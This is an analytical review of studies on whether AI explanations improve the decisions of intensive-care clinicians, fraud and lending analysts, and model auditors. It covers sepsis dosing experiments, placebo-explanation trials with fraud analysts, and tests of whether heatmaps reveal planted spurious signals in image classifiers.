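Intensive-care clinicians pay close attention to change. For *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems*, Clark, Wragg and colleagues (2024) held group interviews with seven nurses and resident doctors in Bristol. One said of the data that "it's all about the trend". Another pointed out that a blood pressure of 120/80, normal for most people, is quite abnormal for some. They also described looking at the patient from the end of the bed, where they learn things that the computer has no record of and that even a perfect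 explanation of the model would therefore leave out.

Because clinicians are interested in trends, software should explain why a patient's risk has changed since they last checked. An elderly patient with failing kidneys may have a high risk every hour, and a list headed by age and kidney function correctly explains it each time. But if the risk doubles overnight, age cannot be the reason, and the nurse needs to know what has changed.

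Software can explain the rise directly by using the patient's earlier record as the reference input, as in the heart rate and lactate example. With integrated gradients or SHAP, the scores then add up to the rise.

Software could instead explain the risk at both times and subtract one set of scores from the other. The differences also add up to the rise in risk, but they can attribute some of it to a measurement that stayed the same. Suppose the risk is $h\times l$, where $h$ is how far the heart rate is above its typical value, in tens of beats a minute, and $l$ is how far lactate is above its own, in millimoles per litre. In the morning $h=1$ and $l=3$. Now $h=4$ and $l$ is still 3.

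| | Heart rate | Lactate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning risk, against typical values | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Current risk, against typical values | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Current scores minus morning scores | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Rise, against the morning's record | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The third row is calculated correctly. Lactate gets half the credit because a fast heart rate adds more risk when lactate is already high. But a doctor who reads "lactate" as the cause of the rise will look for a change in lactate that never happened. A heatmap that shows hourly explanations side by side encourages readers to do the same subtraction by eye.

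Alerts are also harder to explain when a model reads a moving window of data. If the window covers 24 hours, every reading moves back one place each hour and the oldest drops out. The predicted risk can then rise without any new measurement, because a reassuring reading has left the window. A nurse could not see this from a ranked list of current vital signs.

### Does an explanation change the prescription?

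The most direct comparison of AI advice with and without explanations is a study of treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat sepsis with fluid through a drip and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but the best doses for an individual patient are not known. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive-care doctors each prescribed both treatments for 16 patients from a pool of 24. The recommended doses came from the AI Clinician, a system trained on the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients.

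Every doctor worked under four conditions, with different patients in each: the case alone, the case with the doses other doctors had chosen, the case with an AI dose, and the case with an AI dose and a simple explanation of which features mattered most. The table shows how far prescriptions moved, up or down, from those made on the case alone.

| Added to the case | Shift in fluid, ml an hour (standard deviation) | p | Shift in vasopressor, mcg/kg/min (standard deviation) | p |
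|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (86) | 0.872 | 0.04 (0.06) | 0.201 |
| AI dose | 90 (83) | 0.002 | 0.05 (0.09) | 0.010 |
| AI dose and explanation | 85 (60) | 0.007 | 0.05 (0.09) | 0.002 |

The AI's recommended dose changed what doctors prescribed, but adding an explanation had no measurable further effect. The explanation could still have strengthened or weakened the recommendation's influence by a fair amount without the study detecting it. For fluid, the difference between prescriptions with and without the explanation has a 95% interval of roughly −46 to +36 ml an hour, assuming that the standard deviations describe the spread across the 24 patients and that the two AI conditions are independent.

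Nagendran and colleagues offer several reasons why the explanation may have made no difference. The dose alone may have persuaded everyone who could be persuaded, or the explanation may have been too basic. Some doctors said the listed features did not seem physiologically plausible. Doctors may also have got used to skipping the explanation over many similar decisions, although they spent about the same time per case in all conditions.

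The experiment also could not show whether explanations improved doctors' decisions, because there was no agreed right dose. An explanation that helped doctors follow good advice and resist bad advice could have left the average shift unchanged. The experiment did test whether doctors know what influences them. On a scale from 1 to 5, trainees rated the explanations' usefulness at 2.22 on average and consultants at 1.97, and these ratings did not correlate with how closely the doctors followed explained advice. A hospital that surveys its staff about an explanation will therefore learn little about its effect on treatment.

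The comparison depends on the condition with an AI dose and no explanation. Lundberg and colleagues' study had no equivalent condition. Its five anaesthetists predicted dangerously low blood oxygen during surgery either without the system or with both its risk estimates and its explanations, so any improvement may have come from the estimates.

### Unsafe doses at a simulated bedside

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested how doctors respond to dangerous advice. They simulated an intensive-care room with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each of 38 physicians saw six patients with sepsis. The physicians examined each patient and prescribed fluid and vasopressor before seeing the AI's doses, and could then revise their own. They also said whether they would stop the AI's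 doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

The researchers had invented all the advice. Each physician saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones. The unsafe ones were extreme over- or underdoses, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. Every recommendation came with four explanations: the ranked features, the predicted effect on mortality, the most influential training cases, and a sentence on how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives.

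| Recommendation | Trials | Physicians would stop it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 76 | 83% | 75 to 91% |
| Safe | 152 | 29% | 21 to 37% |

The abstract's 92% figure for unsafe advice also counts physicians who asked for a senior opinion. Including them is reasonable, since a senior colleague would probably have caught the error, but asking for an opinion is not the same as rejecting the advice. Junior physicians asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for senior physicians.

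These physicians were good at catching extreme doses. They also rejected many safe ones, which would matter more in ordinary use, where most advice is presumably safe. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations were unsafe and the same rates applied, physicians would reject about 42 of the unsafe recommendations and about 276 of the 950 safe ones. Some of those 276 rejections might reflect legitimate disagreement about treatment. Explanations could still help if they made physicians less likely to reject good advice, a benefit that studies of over-reliance tend to overlook.

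A physician who would stop a dose can still be influenced by it. Festor and colleagues measured influence as

$$\frac{\text{final dose}-\text{initial dose}}{\text{advised dose}-\text{initial dose}}$$

which is 0 for a doctor who ignores the advice and 1 for one who adopts it. They found no significant difference between safe and unsafe advice. Equal influence is less reassuring than it sounds. Take a doctor who starts at 0.10 mcg/kg/min and has an influence of 0.2. Safe advice of 0.15 moves the dose to 0.11, but unsafe advice of 0.50 moves it to 0.18.

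Every physician saw all four explanations every time, so the stopping rates can't show what the explanations contributed. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) provides indirect evidence from eye-tracking glasses. The study counted fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one spot, for the 19 physicians whose glasses worked.

| Where physicians looked | Fixations, safe advice (95% interval) | Fixations, unsafe advice (95% interval) |
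|---|---|---|
| AI screen as a whole | 704 (593 to 814) | 962 (861 to 1,063) |
| A single explanation, on average | 75 (59 to 90) | 94 (77 to 111) |

Unsafe advice clearly drew more attention to the screen, and Nagendran and colleagues attribute almost all of the increase to the recommendation itself. They conclude that the explanations did not appear to keep anyone from following bad advice. But attention to the explanations may have risen too. The average explanation drew 19 more fixations when the advice was unsafe, and a rough calculation from the two intervals puts the true change between about −4 and 42, where the upper end would be a rise of more than half. As Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge, 19 physicians were too few to tell whether there was a real increase.

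The physicians didn't look back at the monitor or the chart more often after unsafe advice either. They may have compared the AI's dose with the one they had just chosen, and an extreme dose would then look wrong without any explanation. In some of the unsafe trials, the nurse tried up to three times to change the physician's mind once they had decided, and succeeded only 5% of the time.

Here, too, physicians' opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to their behavior. They rated the influential training cases the least useful of the four explanations, at 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 4. Yet, relative to its size on the screen, they looked at that explanation the most, about six times as much as expected by chance. They looked at the ranked features the least, about three times as much as expected by chance. Physicians might look longest at the explanation they find hardest to follow, so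 gaze doesn't measure usefulness either.

### Wrong advice in other settings

In other studies, clinicians resisted wrong advice much less well. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10% correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. In radiology, specialists rejected poor advice considerably more often than non-specialists, but it affected them too. *An Exploratory Study*, a paper about language models that interpret urological images, cites a 2023 JAMA study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians' accuracy fell significantly when the researchers deliberately biased the AI model, for example against elderly or obese patients.

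These results probably differ from those in the simulated ward for several reasons. The intensive-care physicians were judging a treatment they routinely prescribe, they had written down their own dose first, and the errors were glaring. A general practitioner who is unsure about a rash has less to check the advice against. A biased model's errors are also harder to spot in individual cases, because each wrong diagnosis may be plausible for that patient.

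There is only weak evidence that explanations help with these less obvious errors, where they should be most useful. Nagendran and colleagues mention a test of a tool for choosing psychiatric medication in which explanations did not protect clinicians from intentionally poor recommendations. In an experiment outside medicine, people followed advice more when it came with an explanation, and poor explanations had as much effect as good ones. They seem to have taken the presence of reasons as a sign of quality. If clinicians did the same, adding an explanation would make them more likely to follow wrong advice.

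### When explanations help

Some favourable results depend on the choice of cases. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), participants saw only correct advice, so anything that made them agree with it more often would also make them more accurate.

The size of this effect is easy to calculate for a diagnosis with two possible answers. Let $p$ be the share of advice that is correct and $a$ the share that clinicians accept, whether or not it is correct. A clinician who rejects the advice gives the other answer, so

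$$\text{accuracy}=pa+(1-p)(1-a)$$

Now add an explanation that contains no information but is persuasive enough to raise acceptance from 70% to 80%.

| Advice that is correct | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 80% |
| 80% | 62% | 68% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

With the empty explanation, clinicians accept 80% of the wrong advice instead of 70% (last two rows), even though the explanation appears to work in the first two rows. Readers can distinguish persuasion from better judgement only if a study reports accuracy separately for correct and wrong advice.

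Medical imaging studies offer a cleaner comparison of clinicians' performance with and without explanations than most work on patient records. The 2026 systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with a model's prediction, then with a heatmap as well. The heatmap came from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the image. Accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. It amounts to about seven of 875 readings, and practice may explain some of it, since the neurosurgeons always saw the heatmap last.

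Less experienced clinicians seem to have more to gain. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, tested a system that recommends insulin doses from hospital records, including recent blood-sugar readings. Clinicians can open a list of the ten items that most influenced each dose. Junior clinicians became significantly more accurate with the full system and felt more confident. Senior clinicians also felt more confident, but their accuracy changed little, which is a warning sign.

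He and colleagues' headline result credits the full system, which supplies a dose as well as reasons. A junior clinician can improve simply by copying a good dose. The explanations were also unusual, because the developers had built medical knowledge into them. A form of SHAP that also scores pairs of features normally chooses its scores $\alpha$ to match the model's outputs on altered records as closely as possible. He and colleagues added penalties for scores that conflict with clinical knowledge:

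$$\min_\alpha\ \text{mismatch with the model}(\alpha)+\sum_k\lambda_k\,\text{Constraint}_k(\alpha)$$

The larger $\lambda_k$ is, the more the explanation follows medical opinion where the model conflicts with it. The team adjusted the constraints until a panel of three specialists found that the explanations agreed with medical common sense. This makes the explanations easier to learn from, which may be what a junior clinician needs, but less useful for catching errors. For example, one constraint deals with missing entries. If the model had learned to respond to the absence of a test, the penalty could remove that response from the explanation while leaving it in the model.

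Nagendran and colleagues describe a similar difference in a study of chest X-rays, where explanations improved the accuracy of non-specialists but not of specialists. A plausible reason is that the explanation points less experienced readers to something a specialist would have seen anyway.

| Task and readers | Input | Comparison with the advice alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis doses, 86 doctors | Patient records | Yes | No extra influence; no agreed right dose |
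| Sepsis doses at a simulated bedside, 38 physicians | Simulated patients, invented advice | No | 83% of unsafe advice stopped; the explanations' share is unknown |
| Insulin doses, junior and senior clinicians | Patient records | Headline result is for dose and reasons together | Juniors more accurate, seniors little changed |
| Brain scans, 35 neurosurgeons | Images | Yes | 87.7% with the prediction, 88.5% with a heatmap added |

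The studies differ in too many ways to prove which conditions matter, but they suggest that explanations help mainly when the advice is correct and the reader is inexperienced. Explanations help little or not at all when specialists see a list of measurements they have already looked at. Clinicians' own knowledge seems to protect them from wrong advice, and making a decision before seeing the AI's may also help. A hospital could have clinicians decide first without explanation software, although this would add time to every case.

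None of these experiments tested whether a dense heatmap over a patient's vital signs helps clinicians reject more false alerts. A trial could test this by randomly showing each alert, true or false, either alone, with its real explanation, or with a placebo such as another patient's explanation. The display would be harmful if clinicians accepted more false alerts with either explanation than with none, and the real explanation's content would add nothing if it worked no better than the placebo.

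## Do explanations improve fraud analysts' decisions?

Fraud researchers ran a trial with placebo explanations in which the participants were three professional analysts who review purchases for a large online merchant. The merchant's model, a random forest, gives each purchase a risk score from 0 to 1,000. Software approves purchases that score below 500, about 82% of them, and declines those above 617, about 3%. The analysts review the purchases in between, plus a few that the merchant's own rules select. They see the addresses, the items, details of the buyer's device and the history of the card or account. They can approve the purchase, decline it or escalate it to a senior colleague, who may contact the customer.

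The analysts therefore work mainly on purchases that the model is unsure about, where an explanation might help more than rechecking the score. The explanation is a ranked list of the six features with the largest scores, shown in red if they raise the risk and green if they lower it. So the results, like most of the evidence from finance, are about lists rather than heatmaps.

### The first experiment

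In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) gave the analysts 1,300 past purchases with known outcomes, half of them fraudulent. The analysts reviewed 200 with only the purchase data, 200 with the model's score added, and 300 with each of three kinds of explanation. The explanations came from LIME, TreeSHAP (a fast version of SHAP for tree-based models), and TreeInterpreter, which follows a purchase down each decision tree and credits each feature with the changes in the prediction along the way.

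| Analysts saw | Correct decisions | Fraud caught | Genuine purchases declined | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| Data, score and TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

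With the score, the analysts were faster but less accurate, barely better than chance. Adding explanations seemed to recover much of the lost accuracy, but none of the gains over the score alone was statistically significant. Jesus and colleagues had chosen the sample size to detect a difference of 15 percentage points, and the largest gain was under nine. The follow-up study describes the increase as significant, but the original tests do not support this.

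The three methods often listed different features for the same purchase. LIME and TreeInterpreter shared 23.5% of their features, fewer than two of the six on each list. One feature appeared in 90% of LIME's lists, and the analysts gave LIME the lowest ratings for helping them decide faster. Yet the analysts agreed with each other most when they used LIME, on 85% of the purchases that all three analysts reviewed, compared with 63% when they used the score alone. Lists that hardly change may make decisions more uniform without making them more accurate, but the analysts had too few purchases in common to be sure.

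### What a wrong decision costs

Accuracy treats a missed fraud of $20 the same as one of $2,000, and a missed fraud the same as a lost sale. For the second study, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), replaced it with percent dollar regret, the share of the merchant's possible revenue that wrong decisions lose. They chose the costs by analysing the merchant's data and consulting the analysts:

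- A genuine sale is worth four times its price, because the customer is expected to bring in three times as much again in future.
- Declining a genuine purchase loses 0.8 times its price. There is a 50% chance of losing the sale (0.5) and a 10% chance of losing the future business (0.1 × 3 = 0.3).
- Approving a fraudulent purchase loses three times its price, which covers the refund, the goods, the fees and the further fraud that lax checks attract.

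With $V$ the total price of the purchases in each group, the measure is

$$\text{PDR}=100\cdot\frac{3\,V_{\text{fraud approved}}+0.8\,V_{\text{genuine declined}}}{4\,V_{\text{all genuine}}}$$

Suppose an analyst reviews two genuine purchases, of $100 and $400, and a fraudulent one of $100. Perfect decisions would be worth 4 × $500 = $2,000.

| The analyst's only mistake | Loss | Regret | Accuracy |
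|---|---|---|---|
| Declines the genuine $100 purchase | $80 | 4% | 2 of 3 |
| Declines the genuine $400 purchase | $320 | 16% | 2 of 3 |
| Approves the fraudulent $100 purchase | $300 | 15% | 2 of 3 |

These analysts have the same accuracy, but the merchant would much prefer the first. Escalated purchases add no regret, because the calculation assumes that the senior analyst gets them right, but each adds 600 seconds to the decision time.

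### The same analysts, with placebo explanations

Amarasinghe and colleagues tested the same three analysts again on new purchases, 500 for each of seven conditions. This time 15% were fraudulent, the true rate among purchases that reach the analysts. Two conditions used placebo explanations, one listing features picked at random and the other listing details with no bearing on fraud, such as the seconds in the purchase's timestamp or the last two digits of the buyer's IP address.

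The last column removes the 600-second penalty for escalations, to show roughly how long the analysts themselves spent.

| Analysts saw | Regret | Correct decisions | Fraud caught | Escalated | Mean seconds | Seconds without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 79.2 | 44 |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% | 51.3 | 38 |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 67.3 | 48 |
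| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% | 65.6 | 49 |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% | 57.7 | 42 |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% | 56.3 | 49 |
| With irrelevant details | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% | 62.2 | 53 |

None of the real explanations reduced regret compared with the score alone, and the small increases could be due to chance. TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter significantly slowed the analysts, by 16 and 14 seconds. Part of the slowdown comes from the time penalty for escalations. With TreeSHAP, the analysts escalated about five more purchases out of 500, which accounts for six of the 16 seconds. Similarly, about 22 of the 28 seconds saved by the score came from fewer escalations rather than faster reading.

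The experiment could have missed a useful benefit. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) later reported 90% intervals for the analysts' regret. A rough calculation from those intervals puts the true effect of TreeSHAP on regret between about −3 and +4 percentage points. A fall of three points would remove a third of the regret that remains with the score alone, which would be valuable to a large merchant.

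Real explanations made the analysts more confident but not more often right. They said "I'm sure" for 12% of purchases with the data alone and 24% with the score. The explanations added more than ten percentage points and also led the analysts to rate the information more highly. With placebos, their confidence fell back to about the level for the score alone, and they rated the quality of the information lower than that of the raw data alone, even though it still included all of that data. They evidently noticed that the placebo lists were poor, but their regret was about the same as with real explanations. Added confidence without better accuracy is a liability in this job because analysts escalate cases when they are in doubt.

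The analysts' decisions may have changed more than the regret figures suggest. They declined 17% of purchases when they saw only the score, and 12 to 16% in every later condition, whether the explanation was real or a placebo. The share of fraud they caught also fell, from 49% to 38%, but each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so the drop amounts to about eight purchases. It may be due to chance, or the analysts may have become more lenient as the experiment went on.

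### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the fraud rate. The table below shows what the accuracy would be at each rate, given the shares of fraud caught and of genuine purchases declined in the second study.

| Analysts saw | Accuracy with 15% fraud | Accuracy with 50% fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase data only | 76% | 65% |
| Data and score | 82% | 69% |
| With irrelevant details | 81% | 60% |
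| Nothing, and approved every purchase | 85% | 50% |

At the true fraud rate, an analyst who approved everything would have been right more often than the real analysts were in any condition. However, if fraudulent and genuine purchases had the same average price, that analyst's regret would be about 13%, worse than any result in the study. The irrelevant details also look harmless at 15% fraud but damaging at 50%, although the analysts' behaviour is the same in both columns. Measuring accuracy on an artificial sample that is half fraud gives missed fraud far more weight than it would have if accuracy were measured on the analysts' real work.

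However, the fraud rate can't explain why the score reduced accuracy in the first study and increased it in the second. Even at 50% fraud, the second study's analysts would have done better with the score than without it. The second study used different purchases and let analysts escalate them, and chance probably played a part. If the result for the score alone was unusually poor in the first study, every explanation would have looked helpful by comparison. The results on explanations therefore differ less than they first appear to, since neither study found a significant gain in accuracy from adding explanations to the score.

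Three analysts are too few to represent the profession. Amarasinghe and colleagues fitted a regression that allowed for differences between the three and for purchase price, and the slowdowns remained, so one slow analyst did not produce the result. The regression cannot show how analysts elsewhere would react. The evidence for this merchant is stronger than a sample of three would usually provide, because the three were all the analysts available for the job.

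The fixed order of the conditions is harder to correct for. All three analysts began with the data alone, then got the score, then the explanations, starting with TreeSHAP and ending with the placebos. By the time they saw the placebos, they had had time to get used to the lists or learn to ignore them. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest this as one reason TreeSHAP led to slower decisions and more escalations than random features did. The comparison between real and placebo explanations would have been cleaner if each purchase had been equally likely to come with either.

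During the experiment, the analysts also didn't get the feedback on their decisions that they would get at work. In interviews afterwards, they said they wanted the explanation to rearrange the screen so that the relevant details were easier to find. They also asked to see how the highlighted features had corresponded with past decisions. Without a record of how often a red "new delivery address" had turned out to be fraud, an analyst has little basis for deciding how much weight to give it.

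### Simulated analysts

Experiments with professionals are expensive, so Martin and colleagues tried to reproduce the result with simulated analysts, which are models that learn to separate fraud from genuine purchases using what a human analyst would see on the screen. For each condition, they trained a random forest on 1,000 purchases and tested it on 500 others. An explanation can add information about the weight a fraud model trained on far more purchases gives to facts about the customer, though it adds no new facts.

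| Information | Simulated analysts' regret | Human analysts' regret | Fraud model's own regret on these purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, no explanation | 9.7% | 9.2% | 13.3% |
| TreeInterpreter | 7.1% | 10.0% | 10.2% |
| TreeSHAP | 8.1% | 9.7% | 10.9% |
| LIME | 10.3% | 11.6% | 16.4% |

(Martin and colleagues' recalculation gave 9.2% for humans with the score alone, not 8.9%, perhaps because they excluded different practice purchases.)

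The simulated analysts did not do significantly better with explanations than without them. The human study found the same, which Martin and colleagues take as initial evidence for running simulations first. This evidence is weak, because two small studies can easily both find no significant difference. The 90% interval for the simulated analyst without an explanation ran from 4.7% to 12.7%, wide enough to include the results for all three explanations. A more convincing test would check whether an explanation known to help people also helps the simulated analysts.

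The simulated analysts also did not behave much like real ones. Their outputs predicted which purchases the humans would call fraudulent with an area under the ROC curve between 0.68 and 0.73, and the fraud score predicted this about equally well. Martin and colleagues say the method measures how much usable information an explanation contains, not how a person would reason with it.

The table's last column shows that the fraud model itself did worst on the purchases that the analysts saw with LIME, so those purchases were probably harder to judge or more expensive to get wrong. LIME's regret of 11.6% may therefore be due as much to the particular purchases as to the explanations.

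Martin and colleagues also removed the purchase data and left only the score and the explanation. With TreeInterpreter, the simulated analysts' regret hardly changed (7.2%), but with LIME it rose to 15.2%. They suggest that a shorter screen like this could save analysts time. But without the purchase data, analysts could miss an innocent reason for a red feature. For example, a gift message could explain a new delivery address, but an analyst who saw only six features might never see the message.

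### Money laundering and credit

Banks now give explanations to the analysts who look for money mules, customers whose accounts receive the proceeds of fraud and pass them on. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at OCBC, a bank in Singapore. A model scores customers on 280 features, most of them totals and ratios over the past 7 to 180 days. TreeSHAP identifies the ten that mattered most to the score, and a language model turns them into a short text for a team of three analysts. The analysts had found charts of the SHAP scores slow to read, and said the text made alerts easier to sort.

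The share of alerts that analysts confirmed as mules rose from 61% under the bank's old rules to 89% under the new system, while monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302. Confirmed mules therefore rose from about 129 a month to about 269. These figures compare the whole new system with the old rules, so they can't show what the explanations contributed. The analysts who confirmed the alerts had also read the explanations. If persuasive text made them more willing to confirm an alert, the share would rise even if the alerts were no better. Independent investigators who had not read the text could test for this by checking a sample of the confirmed cases.

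Even the people who build such a system can misread its scores. Zhang and colleagues report that low transaction activity lowered the SHAP scores, which indicates lower risk. They then conclude the opposite, that financially inactive accounts are a stronger sign of a mule.

Other recent studies with finance professionals measured their opinions of explanations. In *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026), 24 anti-money-laundering professionals rated explanations organised as a path higher than lists of features. In *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026), expert underwriters preferred explanations from a language model tuned for the task to those from an untuned one. The fraud analysts preferred real explanations to placebos but did not make better decisions, so neither result is a reason to expect these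 explanations to improve decisions.

The most favourable evidence comes from lending. Lu and Zhang, in *1 + 1 > 2?*, ran a field experiment with loan evaluators at a large Asian microloan company. They varied how much information the evaluators had about each applicant and whether the model's advice came with an explanation. The evaluators did not improve on the model when they had only a large volume of information or only an explanation. With both, their decisions became more accurate and less biased by gender. Lu and Zhang think the combination made evaluators stop and rethink, and led them to connections in the data they would otherwise have missed.

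This is a real benefit in a workplace, so the fraud result does not hold everywhere. But the fraud analysts also had a lot of information, with more than 100 features for each purchase, and explanations did not measurably help them. One possible reason is that they had little time to rethink their decisions, since they spent less than a minute on a typical purchase and were trying to balance speed against correctness.

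Encouraging people to question the AI's advice may matter more than explaining it. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports on another field experiment by Lu, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically. The experiment did not test explanations, but a bank could compare them with this cheap alternative.

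Many credit experiments use members of the public rather than professionals. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) uses loan approval partly because most laypeople are familiar with it. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority tested whether consumers could spot errors in a credit decision. Its research note, *Credit where credit is due*, reports that the effect of an explanation depended on whether the error was in the applicant's data or in the algorithm's logic. The distinction is useful for professionals too, since an analyst can look up an applicant's income but can't look up whether a rule is correct. However, consumers and underwriters have different knowledge, so the effect may not be the same size for underwriters.

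The largest gap in the evidence concerns true time-series displays. *TimeSHAP* (2020) explains a recurrent network that detects when a criminal has taken over a bank account. It scores whole events, features across all events, and single features of single events, so an analyst could see which login or payment triggered the alert. Domain experts confirmed that the highlighted events followed a familiar pattern, in which the criminal enrols, logs in and then makes a transaction. Their agreement shows that the explanation was plausible. A display like this might help where lists of six features did not, because it shows the order of events, which the lists leave out. A search of the literature on fraud and money-laundering analysts, loan officers, underwriters and explanations of sequences found no experiment that measured whether such displays help. The search did not cover trade surveillance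 or financial forecasting.

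## Can a reviewer discover that a model relies on the wrong signal?

Auditors, unlike fraud analysts or doctors on duty, use explanations to search many cases for signs that a model relies on a spurious signal. A spurious signal is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful link to the condition or event. Ideally, auditors do this before a hospital or bank starts to use the model. Even critics of using explanations at the bedside largely accept using them for audits.

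A single odd heatmap can suggest that a model relies on the wrong signal, but it can't establish that. *ExSum* (2022) describes a collection of chest X-rays in which most of the COVID-19 images came from one hospital and carried its watermark. The claim that a model relies on the watermark applies to any image that has one, so an auditor has to look at more such images to support it. To know which images to look at, the auditor must first have thought of the watermark.

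Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) point out in *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation* that in published cases where explanations exposed a shortcut, the researchers often knew or suspected the signal beforehand. The paper tests whether explanations also help someone who doesn't know what to look for.

### Models with a planted shortcut

Adebayo and colleagues trained image classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. In each experiment, they added an artificial signal to the training images of only one class. The signal was a hospital tag (the letters "MGH"), a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. The hand X-ray model sorts images into five stages of development, and they added the signal to the pre-puberty images.

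They then checked that the model had learned the shortcut. Let $f(x)$ be the class that the model predicts for image $x$, and $j$ the class that had the signal in training. Using images without the signal, they calculated

$$\text{spurious score}=P\big(f(x\text{ with the signal added})=j\ \big|\ f(x)\neq j\big)$$

If the model assigns 200 images to other classes and pasting in the tag switches 180 of them to pre-puberty, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as dependent on a signal if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

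Because they had both kinds of model, they could compare heatmaps in three ways. The table shows the average similarity for integrated gradients on the hand X-rays, on a scale where 1 means identical. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate.

| Measure | Heatmaps compared | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Dependent model on images with the signal, against a map that colours only the signal | 0.67 | 0.19 |
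| Unknown signal ("cause for concern") | Dependent and normal models, both on images without the signal | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| False alarm | Dependent and normal models, both on images with the signal | 0.53 | 0.47 |

A good method scores high on the first measure and low on the other two. The heatmaps highlighted the tag when the model depended on it. They did not reveal the blur, even to someone who knew about it, because a blurred background has no distinctive spot to highlight.

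The false alarms are more worrying for an auditor. Heatmaps from normal models often coloured the tag too, although adding the tag hardly ever changed those models' predictions. With the plain gradient on the dog photographs, the normal model's maps were closer to "only the tag matters" (0.76) than the dependent model's were (0.71). Colour on a suspicious object therefore justifies a test but doesn't establish that the model relies on the object.

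The measure for unknown signals is harder to interpret. A score of 0.35 means that the two models' heatmaps looked quite different, but the wrong signal may not be the reason. Two normal models that start training from different random weights may also produce different heatmaps, and the measure doesn't allow for this. An auditor also has only one model, with no normal model to compare it with. Adebayo and colleagues are right that nobody would notice the problem from these heatmaps, but the similarity scores alone are not enough to prove it.

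They also tested two other kinds of explanation. TCAV measures how sensitive a class is to a concept that the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes without false alarms, but only when the user entered them as concepts. It struggled with the blur even when the user entered it as a concept. The other method lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. It can reveal the tag if the auditor happens to choose a test image with a tag and notices that the listed images also have tags.

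### What 200 people noticed

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They told only one of the two groups about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

| Participants saw | Not told: normal model | Not told: dependent model | Told: normal model | Told: dependent model |
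|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the participants who were warned about possible signals and used TCAV rejected the model that relied on one. The warning did not change the median ratings of participants who saw heatmaps.

The result is slightly less bleak than the paper's title suggests. Uninformed participants with a heatmap gave the dependent model a median rating of 3. They gave the normal model a 4, and people without explanations also gave the dependent model a 4. A 3 is hesitation rather than rejection, but hesitation during an audit could lead to a proper test. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to show how many participants hesitated for the right reason.

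The study used images, and Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings carry over to time series. The participants were also mostly not experts in a field like medicine or fraud detection. About half had trained a machine-learning model, and 52 of the 200 had no familiarity with machine learning. A cardiologist might spot an oddity in an ECG that these participants would miss, or might explain it away more easily.

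### What a classifier can find in a heatmap

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reached a more hopeful conclusion by replacing the human reader with a second model. They trained 100 image classifiers that depended on a planted signal and 100 that did not. They trained the second model to tell the two groups apart using explanations from 70 classifiers in each group, then tested it on explanations from the remaining 60. The explainer divergence score is the second model's accuracy on this test, where guessing would give 50%.

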